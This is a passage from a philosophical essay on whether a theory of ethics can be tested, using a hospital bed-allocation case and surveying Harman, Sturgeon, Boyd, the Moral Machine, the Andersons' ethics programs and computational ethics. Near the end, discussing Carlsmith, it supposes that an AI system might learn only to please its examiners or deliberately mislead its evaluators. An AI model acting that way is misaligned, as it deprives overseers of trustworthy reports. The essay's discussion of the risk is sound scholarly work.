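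Harvard University's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes, condenses this reasoning. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation. Hume's gap rules out entailment, and moral facts are never part of the best explanation of non-moral facts. So people cannot have evidence for any moral fact, and therefore there are none. The last step looks too quick, because something can be true without anyone being able to have evidence for it. The number of dinosaurs alive on a given day was odd or even, for example, but nobody will ever have evidence of which. Still, if people cannot have evidence for any moral fact, premise 6 is permanently true, because no theory of ethics can pass a test without evidence.

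Harman himself was more cautious, and allowed that moral facts might reduce to other facts, perhaps facts about people's interests. Facts about the average American reduce in a similar way. They never explain an observation, but people have evidence for them because people can define them in terms of facts about actual Americans. Nobody had managed to say precisely how moral facts would reduce. Nobody can say precisely how colours reduce to physics either, but people still cite colours because doing so simplifies explanations, such as that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman saw no such use for moral facts, even in everyday explanations.

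### Depravity as an explanation

Nicholas Sturgeon thought that many everyday explanations rely on moral facts. His essay "Moral Explanations" (1985) proposes a test, which a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics* sets out. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, then the fact would have been the same had the assumption been false. By this test, Hitler's moral depravity is relevant to explaining why he ordered the extermination of the Jews. Without it, he would also have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that it consisted in, and he would not have given the order. Similarly, if slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it in the United States would probably have grown more slowly. And if children torturing a cat had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been torturing it, and an onlooker would not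 have objected.

Some moral judgments fail this test. Someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is misbehaving would have condemned the children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act doesn't explain that person's judgment.

Harman's defenders can instead apply the test by keeping every non-moral fact about the children the same, supposing only that the act was not wrong, and asking whether the onlooker would still have condemned it. Sturgeon granted that the onlooker would, but he argued that physics fails this version of the test too, since a physicist with wildly mistaken background theories would also "see" a proton when none was there.

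Moral claims are harder to test than this comparison suggests. Physicists can put the cloud chamber in a magnetic field, where protons and electrons curve in opposite directions, and with enough variations of this kind they can discover that a background theory is wrong. Nobody can stage a second burning that matches the first in every non-moral respect but is not wrong, and then see whether onlookers still object, because moral facts cannot change unless some non-moral fact changes too, a premise Sturgeon himself relied on. He gives good grounds for citing depravity in an explanation, but it is less clear how anyone who was wrong about what depravity is could discover the mistake by observation.

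A related worry is that natural facts can explain what we observe without any moral facts. Hitler's racism and paranoia seem enough to explain his orders, without appeal to his depravity. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare responds with the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but that doesn't make its being red irrelevant, especially if the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet dot. The lecture also borrows the philosopher Peter Railton's example of injustice leading to discontent and then revolution. People may revolt over stolen land in one country and rigged courts in another, and "injustice" names what the cases share. This kind of explanation works well when people agree on what counts as unjust. Otherwise, historians could check whose list of injustices better predicts revolts, but that list might only be a good guide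 to what people resent.

The same lecture argues against Harman's assumption that a hypothesis must explain whatever is evidence for it. Staying out too long in the sun today is evidence of sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn does not explain today's behaviour. This objection seems right, and it means the first premise of the Harvard version is too strict. But people learned to expect sunburn by observing exposure and burns separately on many occasions. They have no comparable record of acts paired with independent measurements of their wrongness.

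### Predictions that need a moral premise

Sturgeon also held that moral theories make predictions when combined with other assumptions. One utilitarian principle, for example, says that an act is wrong exactly when some alternative would have produced a better balance of pleasure over pain. Alone, this principle predicts nothing observable. Combined with the belief that deliberately killing a human being is always wrong, it implies that every such killing had some alternative that would have produced a better balance. This is a claim about the world, and one counterexample would refute it. Newton's theory of gravity also predicts nothing about the path of Venus until astronomers add assumptions about which other bodies are pulling on the planet.

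The method applies easily to the hospital. The theory is that the right patient is always the one with more to gain, and the belief is that it is always right to keep a promise about a bed. Together they predict that the patient who was promised the bed will always have more to gain. The case of Ana and Ben refutes this prediction, so either the theory or the belief must be rejected. A consequentialist would reject the belief and a deontologist would reject the theory, but nothing in the patients' records shows which of them is right.

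Astronomers once had a similar choice. In the early nineteenth century Uranus strayed from its predicted path, so either Newton's theory was wrong or an unknown body was pulling on the planet. Astronomers calculated where that body would have to be, and in 1846 observers pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers looked for another planet but never found one, and Einstein's theory later explained the discrepancy. In both cases they could check the background assumption with a telescope without first deciding whether Newton was right.

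Sturgeon's background beliefs are themselves moral, as his critics complain, but physicists' background beliefs are physical, so this cannot be the whole objection. People need to be able to support a background belief without relying on the theory under test or on its denial. A strict utilitarian thinks that only pleasure and pain make an act right or wrong, and so has no independent reason to believe that killing is always wrong. A deontologist has many reasons, but the utilitarian rejects all of them. Ethics has some beliefs that hold whichever theory is correct, such as that the children should leave the cat alone. But it has far fewer than astronomy does, and they rarely help settle the cases people disagree about.

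Evan Jobe, in *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, objected that the same procedure can derive observable predictions from nonsense. In his example, the Absolute smiles on anyone who is happy on a Sunday, and anyone the Absolute smiles on will be happy the next day. Together, these claims imply that anyone who is happy on Sunday will be happy on Monday. If one of those people is miserable on Monday, at least one of the claims is false, but nobody has learned anything about the Absolute. Scientists derive predictions in the same way, so Jobe's example does not single out ethics. It shows that a theory needs more than an observable consequence to count as testable.

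The philosopher W. V. Quine did much to popularise the idea that scientific claims are tested against experience in groups, but he did not extend it to moral claims. In "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978) he called ethics "methodologically infirm" beside science, because whether a predicted event happens does not depend on what the scientist believes, whereas people can judge an act only by their own moral standards. *Quine on Ethics* (1998) explains that he concluded science keeps some claim to correspond to reality and ethics does not. Feleppa, in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, traces this verdict to the lack of moral observation sentences. An observation sentence is one like "It's raining", which competent speakers who are in a position to see will agree in accepting or rejecting. "That's wrong" comes close to being one when said of the burning cat, but not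 when said of giving the bed to Ben. Feleppa also notes that Quine seems to have committed himself elsewhere to the incompatible view that moral judgments can be true or false.

### Goodness as something to investigate

Naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate health. Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) gives the fullest account of how they can do this. Boyd argues that moral realism is as credible as scientific realism, but he does not try to prove that it is true.

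Boyd models goodness on health, which no short definition captures. It consists of many things, such as a sound heart and a good appetite, that tend to sustain one another, and doctors are still learning what it includes. Boyd thinks goodness is a similar cluster. People need medical care, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and some control over their own lives. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and education help to hold them together. An act or policy is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or whatever holds them together.

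Which goods belong in the cluster is then an empirical question, and historical changes serve as the experiments. Boyd argues that people could not have understood what democracy does for the other goods until the first limited democracies existed, and that they could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only after that.

Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, explains why Boyd needs experiments. An experienced chemist's hunch about a new hypothesis is worth more than a Stone Age hunter's because the chemist's training rests on theories that have survived observation. Moral hunches can have the same standing only if the beliefs behind them have been checked against something other than more hunches. Boyd's answer is that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science.

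Social experiments could show whether democracy and education tend to go with health and friendship, but it is harder to see how they could show that goodness is this cluster and not some other. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued this point with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. On a planet much like ours, people use "good" and "right" to guide their actions just as we do, but facts about duties, not about human needs, regulate how they use the words. On a theory like Boyd's, the two populations are talking about different properties, so they would not contradict each other even if one said that Ben should get the bed and the other said Ana should. Most people think they would contradict each other. According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons believe this undercuts "virtually any metaphysically naturalist version of moral realism".

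The dispute continues. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends the philosopher Timothy Williamson's reply to a similar case, which is that both communities may be stating mind-independent truths about different subjects. Boyd said much the same in 1988. The reply may save realism, but it doesn't help the hospital decide who gets the bed. Each community could test a theory of what it calls "good", and both theories could pass, so someone would still have to choose whose "good" to use.

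The other community could be a real one, made up of AI systems. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that an AI system could be said to have its own ethics if it derived moral principles for itself, intended to act on them, and revised them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks that current systems only reflect their designers' ethics, partly because language models produce moral judgments by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). That reason looks weak, because a system that can work out a proof by predicting tokens could work out a moral principle the same way. If Lu is right about the conditions, though, a machine might have a well-tested theory of what it calls "good" and still be unsuitable for allocating beds.

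Railton's version, in "Moral Realism" (1986), starts from individuals. What is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which helps explain why he feels better if he happens to drink some. Railton applies the same idea to moral rightness, counting everyone's interests equally. A society that neglects some group's interests builds up discontent, so injustice can cause revolts. Historians could test whether neglect causes unrest. But infants and people near death don't revolt however badly a society treats them, and whether or not people revolt doesn't show that everyone's interests should count equally.

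Even if Boyd is right, a true and well-tested moral theory might not settle the hospital's decision. He accepts that some hard moral questions have no answer, just as there may be no fact about which of two patients is healthier when one has a bad heart and the other bad lungs. The choice between Ana's promise and Ben's larger gain could be one of these questions.

### Living with the results

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that people test value judgments by acting on them and living with the results. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he distinguished saying that something satisfies, which reports a fact, from saying that it is satisfactory, which predicts that it "will do". He treated a value judgment as a hypothesis about what will happen if people act on it. If the hospital always put survival ahead of promises, it might find after a year that patients no longer believed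 their doctors. It would then have a reason to change the rule, and perhaps its aim.

Someone still has to judge that losing patients' trust is a bad result. Dewey answered that this judgment is also a hypothesis that people can test. If so, no single judgment has to be beyond question, though a community with different values might interpret the same year's results quite differently.

Held (1983), in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, also wants people to test moral theories by acting, but denies that the test is empirical. She calls the evidence moral experience, by which she means choosing, approving or disapproving, and living with the outcome. For example, someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer may watch one being punished and find that they believe it less than they thought. Someone who thinks that helping people matters much less than not harming them may change their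 mind after seeing a person starve. Held does not count thought experiments as tests because they only compare one part of a person's moral outlook with another, so the case of Room 306 would not qualify.

The obvious objection is that a person needs a moral theory to judge that they acted rightly, so their judgment does not test the theory independently. Held replies that a theory can imply what someone should do but the person must still choose, and that scientific observations also depend on theory. This reply is reasonable but limited. A more serious problem is that a test based on the approval of whoever made the choice can leave out the people it harmed. Many slaveholders, for example, were content with the results of owning slaves. The test is also hard to repeat, since two doctors may make the same choice on the same night and only one may regret it.

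Either version would create a difficulty for the main argument. If people can test a theory of ethics only by acting on it, the hospital must act on an untested theory to get a tested one. Doctors already act on untested theories whenever they allocate a bed. A program could make its choices under the same conditions, with a doctor approving each one, but the doctor would have to accept the results before anyone knew whether the theory was sound.

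### Considered judgments as data

Most moral philosophers use a less demanding method, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They start with the judgments they are most confident of, made calmly and without a personal stake, and look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they give up whichever they find less convincing. Someone who begins with the principle of saving the greater number will find that it conflicts with their judgment about Room 306, and may amend it to forbid using people without their consent to save others. The amended principle seems to condemn conscripting soldiers to defend a city. If that conclusion is unacceptable, the principle has to change again, and the process continues until no conflicts remain, which may never happen.

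Judgments about cases are like data in some ways. They can surprise the person who makes them and lead someone to reject a theory they liked. Researchers can collect them by repeatable methods. Boyd adds that scientists adjust theories, observations and methods to one another in much the same way that people adjust moral theories and judgments. He admits that the moral method depends so much on people's starting beliefs that it looks more like a way of constructing a morality than of discovering one. His defence works only if those beliefs are already roughly true.

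The difficulty of testing moral claims becomes clear when someone discards a moral judgment. A chemist who suspects a thermometer can put it in melting ice. If it reads 4°C instead of 0°C, the chemist has a reason to discard the morning's readings that doesn't depend on the theory they threatened. People who suspect a moral judgment can usefully check whether the judge was tired, misinformed or bribed. But they have only other moral judgments to go by when checking whether a rested, well-informed and honest judge tends to be right.

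The data also do not always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* points out that two people can accept that capital punishment deters nobody and still disagree about whether it is justified, because one thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its consequences. Each might reach a consistent equilibrium, and so might a computer that adjusted their beliefs for them.

A clash with a judgment that almost everyone shares is still a good reason to reject a theory. But it shows that the theory is false only if people's firm beliefs are a reliable guide to what is wrong, which is what Harman questioned.

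### If there is nothing to test

Expressivists, whose view Harman called moderate nihilism, think the search for evidence rests on a misunderstanding, because a moral judgment expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. Expecting it to explain an observation would be like expecting "Alas!" or "Close the door!" to explain one. Expressivists can still condemn cruelty to cats, because they disapprove of it.

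Expressivism has difficulties with logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* notes, someone who says that eating meat is not morally wrong does not seem to be expressing any particular emotion, and it is unclear how "not" could apply to something that is neither true nor false. Expressivists' proposed solutions remain controversial. Sinclair argues that expressivists can accept Sturgeon's examples, such as the claim that Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved, so these explanations do not decide between expressivism and its rivals.

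If expressivism is true, premise 5 requires something that cannot exist. The word "yet" in the conclusion is then misleading, because the argument implies that people would never be justified in ceding a moral decision. Few expressivists would accept that implication. They could reject premise 5 and ask instead whether the machine acts on attitudes that people endorse after getting the facts right. Lenman, who thinks that moral concepts exist mainly to negotiate conflicts over what to do, imagines a doctor who wants to redefine medicine as the pursuit of more cancer cells. He says people would ignore this doctor because they care about health, and would not need an objective moral truth to justify doing so. If people agreed on all their goals, the remaining questions would belong to sciences such as medicine and economics. On this view, the hospital lacks an agreement about beds, which a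 tested theory would not supply.

Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that moral judgments are factual claims and that all of them are false, because the world contains no moral facts. Any theory of ethics on which Ben or Ana ought to get the bed would then be false. Premise 6 would be permanently true, but the argument would undermine itself. Its conclusion is that people are not justified in ceding moral decisions, and if "justified" is a moral word, an error theorist must reject that conclusion too. The error theorist could still advise against ceding the decision on grounds of self-interest, for instance because anyone might one day need the bed. That advice would depend on how well the machine served the people who gave it the job, which they could investigate without a theory of ethics.

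## Theories of morality built from data, experiment and simulation

Researchers can try to build and test a theory of ethics whatever philosophers conclude about whether moral claims can be tested. A theory that settled the choice between Ana and Ben and passed its tests would refute premise 6. Anthropologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have made serious attempts, and some of their theories have passed tests. But the part that passed usually describes what people value, and the hospital needs to know what it ought to do.

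### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They took the problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. For instance, two people who trade favours both do better than two who don't, but each is tempted to accept a favour and return nothing. A habit of reciprocating solves this. The other solutions are helping kin, helping one's group, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Bravery and deference count as cooperation because rivals who display their strength, and back down when they are weaker, avoid a fight that would hurt them both.

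The theory predicts that people in every culture will regard all seven behaviours as morally good. This was a fairly risky prediction. John Locke wrote in 1690 that for almost any moral principle, some society condemns it, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz still doubted in 2007 that anyone had identified a universal moral rule.

To test it, Curry and his co-authors collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of particular societies). The paragraphs covered a ready-made sample of 60 societies from around the world. Coders then marked every place where a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of dominance. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

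The ratio of 961 to 1 makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. The coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and such phrases already sound like praise. Two of the three coders co-wrote the paper. The third, who did not know the hypothesis, at first agreed with them only moderately overall and poorly on fairness, though the three later resolved their differences. Fairness appeared in only nine of the 60 societies. However, a society may approve of a behaviour that its ethnography does not mention, and no society in the sample condemned any of the seven behaviours overall. Researchers later used a computer to code the same archive and also found most of the seven values in most societies.

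The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, was unsure what would falsify the theory. Some utilitarians deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, pointed out that many moral rules hinder cooperation. A ban on selling kidneys, for example, blocks exchanges that would benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues answered that strategies for cooperation sometimes misfire, especially when applied to new problems such as organ transplants. This may be true, but a theory that can explain both helpful and harmful rules is harder to refute.

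The theory is descriptive, which is a larger problem for premise 6. The ethnographies show that people nearly everywhere approve of respecting property, but societies differed over what a person could own, and some allowed slavery. Widespread approval of respect for property does not make slavery right. Curry and colleagues suggest that the theory can separate morally good ways of living from bad ones, but it can do so only if "good" means "cooperative", and no ethnography can test that definition.

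The description would not help the hospital much anyway. Keeping a promise to Ana is a form of reciprocity, which people everywhere seem to approve of, but they also approve of helping a member of their group who is in greater need. Someone has to rank the two, and the researchers could not measure rankings from the ethnographies. Their impression was that societies rank such values differently, with some putting family above the group and others the group above family.

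### Forty million choices about a car

The Moral Machine, an online game launched in 2016, measured how players ranked potential victims of a car crash. Players chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay in its lane or swerve, with deaths either way. The possible victims were passengers or pedestrians, and some were cats or dogs. They varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Because the computer varied the features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised or lowered a character's chance of being spared.

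*The Moral Machine experiment*, published by Edmond Awad and his co-authors in 2018, drew on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their participants' choices, they found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one many Asian and Islamic countries, and the Southern one much of Latin America along with some countries under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster.

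A bed-allocation program would need numbers like these. If Ana is 25 and Ben is 80, the program could look up how much weight players gave to age. But that weight would differ between Tokyo and Bogotá, and the data don't show which is right. The players were also volunteers, disproportionately young and male.

The design of the game may have produced some of the preferences. Players had to choose one group or the other, so they could not say that age should make no difference. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people chose to treat everyone equally when given that option. "The Moral Machine Experiment" does not claim to show what cars should do. It argues that public preferences need not be the main guide to policy, but that policymakers should know about them because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. Others have since used the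 dilemmas to benchmark AI models against the players' choices, though the experiment never justified using those choices as a standard.

### Wellbeing as the measure

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Sam Harris proposes to ground ethics in the wellbeing of conscious creatures, which he thinks science can study. He asks readers to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. If anything is bad, he argues, this is, and any move away from it is an improvement. How far a law or custom moves people away from it depends on facts about their brains and circumstances. He concludes that moral questions have right answers that science can in principle discover, though he does not think polling people can settle them. The landscape of the title has many peaks because quite different societies might do equally well.

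Unlike the previous two projects, this one is openly normative. It uses measurements of wellbeing from psychology, neuroscience and economics to reach conclusions about how people should live. But it is more a research programme than a finished theory, and Harris reported no test that it could have failed.

Most critics attack the premise that wellbeing is what matters. Ryan Born, whose essay won a contest Harris held for the best critique of *The Moral Landscape*, argued that science cannot establish this premise and can only tell people who already accept it how to increase wellbeing. Harris replied that every science rests on values it cannot prove. Physicists assume that they should respect evidence and logic, and doctors assume that health is worth having. In his view, medicine is still a science even though it cannot prove the value of health to someone who would rather be ill.

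This seems a good reply to anyone who doubts that universal misery is bad. It helps much less at the hospital, where people all agree that wellbeing matters but disagree about whether anything else does, such as the promise to Ana. The comparison with medicine has the same limit, because a doctor can't decide which of two patients to treat just by assuming that health is worth having.

A second objection concerns how to add up wellbeing. Suppose one policy gives ten patients three extra good years each, and another gives a single patient forty. The second produces the larger total, but many people would choose the first. Harris accepts that such questions are hard, but argues that a question can have an answer in principle even if nobody can find it in practice, such as how many birds are in flight at this moment. However, people already know what a correct count of birds would be, while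 to agree on what counts as the most wellbeing they must first decide whether to maximise the total, favour the worst off or do something else. They cannot settle that by scanning brains.

### Strategies in competition

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson used simulation to investigate which moral principles it is rational to follow. He built on David Gauthier's argument that self-interested people would do well to accept moral constraints, because others will then cooperate with them. Danielson wrote moral strategies as short computer programs and had them play games against one another.

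Danielson's main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Danielson let the programs inspect each other before they chose, so each could respond to its opponent's disposition.

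In one example, four of these players each play the others once. One always cooperates and one always defects. The third, a conditional cooperator, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. The fourth, a reciprocal cooperator, also requires that the other player would otherwise defect. The player who always cooperates scores 3, the one who always defects and the conditional cooperator score 7 each, and the reciprocal cooperator wins with 9.

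Danielson favoured the reciprocal cooperator, which gives up the gains from cheating when the other player insists on cooperation in return. But it wins here by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, the only player that would never harm anyone, and many people would call that a vice. The result also depends on which other players are included. Without the unconditional cooperator, the two remaining cooperators tie on 4 points and the defector comes last with 2.

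Anyone can repeat such a simulation, and its results can refute a claim that a strategy benefits those who use it in a given population. It tests a moral theory only for people who accept Gauthier's idea that morality consists of the constraints that self-interested agents would find worthwhile. That idea is hard to apply in an intensive-care unit, because Ana and Ben are both too ill to offer the hospital anything in return.

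### A principle learned from ethicists

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson have argued that machines are well suited to testing the consequences of applying a moral theory consistently. People tend to estimate where they should calculate, overlook some options and favour people close to them. A program can apply the theory strictly, which makes any unwelcome results harder to ignore.

Their first program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain that a user rates how pleasant each action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that effect is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two ratings for each person and adds up the results for each action. In Harman's case, a healthy man's organs could save five patients. If living rates 2 and dying −2 for all six people, and every outcome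 has a likelihood of 0.8, killing the man scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6, or 6.4. Leaving him alone scores −6.4, so the program recommends killing him.

The three researchers rejected the theory because it permits this kind of killing. The program, Jeremy, could work out what utilitarianism implies, but people had to judge whether the implication was acceptable. Jeremy therefore automates the equivalent of deriving a scientific prediction, but not of checking it against observation.

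They next tried to learn a principle from ethicists' verdicts. Their program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores both options on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each score ranges from −2 for a serious violation of the duty to 2 for full satisfaction.

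In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die of an infection without it. Trying again to persuade him scores 2 for preventing harm, 2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and 2. The ethicists favored accepting it because the patient had made a fully autonomous decision about his own body. The program therefore had to find a rule on which a 3-point advantage on autonomy outweighs a 4-point disadvantage on each of the other two duties.

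The harm and the lost benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal can be fully autonomous or not, so the dilemma has 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned from four of them. It started with a rule so loose that it ranked every action above every other, and tightened the rule until it gave the right verdict in all four cases. Under the resulting principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This principle also gave the answers the researchers thought correct in the other 14 cases.

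The principle is sensible, but the most difficult judgment comes before the program runs. Someone has to decide what counts as a fully autonomous refusal and give the program the answer as a number. In another training case, a man with a large growth on his face refuses safe surgery because he is resigned to being an outcast. His doctor thinks depression explains the refusal, so the program recommends trying again to persuade him. If the doctor had thought the refusal fully autonomous, the program would have recommended accepting it.

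*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas, including when a car should take control from its driver. The program starts with no list of duties and builds one from cases. If two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts, an ethicist must say what distinguishes them. For instance, the car should take over from a driver who is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital. The second driver is trying to prevent harm to a person, so preventing harm becomes one of the features the program uses.

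This procedure exposes contradictions, but it also makes the principle hard to refute, because someone can always add a feature that reconciles the ethicists' verdicts. Only verdicts on new cases can count against the principle, so the test needs many new cases.

In the test, five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88 percent, matched the program's. But the program had already learned from the cases in about 60 percent of the questions. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four matched it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 percent. No question had a majority against the program. The most disputed questions concerned patients who refuse treatment, the topic the project had started with.

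By then the Andersons had already put the learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine (Anderson and Anderson, 2010, *Robot Be Good*). A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop. As time passes, the case for interrupting the patient grows stronger, until under the principle the robot should remind the patient and eventually email an overseer. People who use the robot this way have ceded a small moral decision to it on the basis of one narrow principle, without a general theory of ethics. This counts against the strong form of the main argument if ethicists' agreement is good enough evidence that the principle is right.

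This method can't settle whether Ana or Ben gets the intensive-care bed, because Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and ethicists disagree about this one. The method is also difficult to extend to other clinical dilemmas, because ethicists agree less about many of them than about refusals of treatment. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues present an algorithm that advises on a range of such dilemmas, and explain that it was hard to choose a moral theory to base it on. They had to choose one before the algorithm could advise anyone, so the algorithm could not justify the choice.

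### Reflective equilibrium with data

*Computational ethics*, a 2022 paper by Awad, Levine and colleagues, proposed a version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium that uses code and data. Researchers write moral principles as formulas or programs, and collect judgments about cases from representative samples of both experts and the public. They then run the principles on test cases and make revisions wherever the results conflict with the judgments. Awad had led the Moral Machine experiment, and both Andersons were among the paper's co-authors.

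The main example is kidney exchange, in which an algorithm matches donors with compatible patients. Maximising the number of transplants is an incomplete rule, because several sets of matches may achieve the same maximum and save different people. Suppose the designers break ties by favouring patients in better general health. When they run the algorithm on real patient data, they may find that it disadvantages poor patients, who tend to have more illnesses. Their reaction may reveal a principle about fairness that they already held but had not stated. They can then write that principle into the algorithm and test it again.

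This method has advantages over a philosopher working alone. One person's odd intuition matters less, every principle has to produce a definite result, and other people can repeat the whole process. In these respects it comes closer to a testable theory of ethics than any earlier attempt. But when a principle and a judgment conflict, the method does not determine which should give way. For instance, Germany's rule against using age in self-driving cars conflicts with surveys in which respondents typically spare the young. Awad and colleagues leave open which should prevail, but suggest that political philosophy and democratic methods may help to decide.

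They also suggest using the judgments that people would make under ideal conditions, without ignorance, inattention or bias. Researchers could ask people which features of a kidney patient are morally relevant, discard those they call irrelevant, such as race, and estimate the weight of the rest from choices between pairs of patients. This would remove some obvious mistakes, but deciding what counts as a bias is partly a moral question. A utilitarian might well call loyalty to Ana a bias, while a deontologist might well call it the reason to give her the bed.

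They also discuss intensive care directly. An algorithm trained on past decisions about scarce beds could uncover criteria that doctors use without realising it. If the hospital's records showed that doctors usually kept their promises even when another patient had more to gain, the committee would still have to decide whether the practice was sound or only a habit.

### Whether AI could produce the theory

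AI systems have now settled some famous problems in mathematics, so they might also succeed where moral philosophers have failed. But people cannot check results in the two subjects the same way. A mathematical proof can be written in a formal language and every step checked by a fairly simple program, so mathematicians do not need to trust the system that found the proof or understand how it did so. The program also helps to train such systems, because it identifies which of their attempts succeeded.

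Nobody has such a checker for ethics. A computer could confirm that a verdict about the bed follows from a principle, but people disagree about the principle itself. Mathematicians also start from unproved axioms, but they largely agree on which ones to use, and someone who doubts an axiom can still accept that the theorem follows from it. The hospital has to act on the verdict, so it needs to know more than whether the verdict follows from the principle.

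Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has written for years about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) he compares philosophy to a debate that may never end, since someone can always find a new reply to the latest argument. Nobody can say exactly what good philosophers do, so programmers can't write the ability into code, and it is hard to tell whether a machine has learned it. Dai worries that AI could speed up technology much more than it speeds up philosophy, leaving people with powerful tools and no better idea of how to use them.

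A hopeful reply is that machines might learn to do philosophy from examples, as people do, without having a definition of it. They could also help without producing a complete moral theory. Most people who hear about the healthy man whose organs could save five patients immediately see that the case counts against always saving the greater number, though few would have thought of it themselves. An AI system could search for thousands of such cases, and people could judge each one.

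Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, argues that if a system lets people correct it and doesn't try to influence them, they can leave hard philosophical questions open and keep working on them with its help. This would make a testable theory of ethics less urgent. But the hospital has to assign tonight's bed before philosophers settle these questions, and it will have to rely on some answer to the question of who should get it.

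In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the closely related question of whether AI systems could do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this work is easy to evaluate because it aims to improve a measurable score. Experiments are harder, but scientists have long experience of evaluating them. Conceptual work is the hardest, since experts often disagree about whether an argument is good. Carlsmith suggests that people can assess the process as well as the output, by studying how a system's behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another and by examining its internal workings. He is cautiously optimistic that automated experiments, which people can check more easily, could improve these methods before anyone has to rely on automated conceptual work.

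Applied to ethics, this would mean testing a system on reasoning that people can check, such as finding planted errors in philosophical arguments or identifying which premise a conclusion depends on. Good results would give people some reason to trust its reasoning about less familiar moral questions. But a system that had only learned to please its examiners could do equally well, and its faults would appear on questions where the examiners could no longer recognise a good answer. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and also considers that a system might deliberately mislead its evaluators.

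### Using a machine's theory to validate machines

Suppose an AI system does produce a theory of ethics, and the hospital uses it to test the program that allocates beds. If the same system also chooses the patients, the test oracle lacks the independence from the machine that premise 3 requires. Two systems from different companies would be better, but much of their training text might be the same, so they might share mistakes, as Weyuker's two teams could.

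This is not a reason to reject every theory a machine proposes. A good theory of ethics would be good even if it came from a machine nobody trusted, just as a proof is valid whoever finds it. The reasoning becomes circular only when people accept the theory because the machine recommends it. They have then ceded a far larger moral decision than who gets the bed, and according to the main argument, they would have needed a tested theory of ethics before they could justifiably do so.

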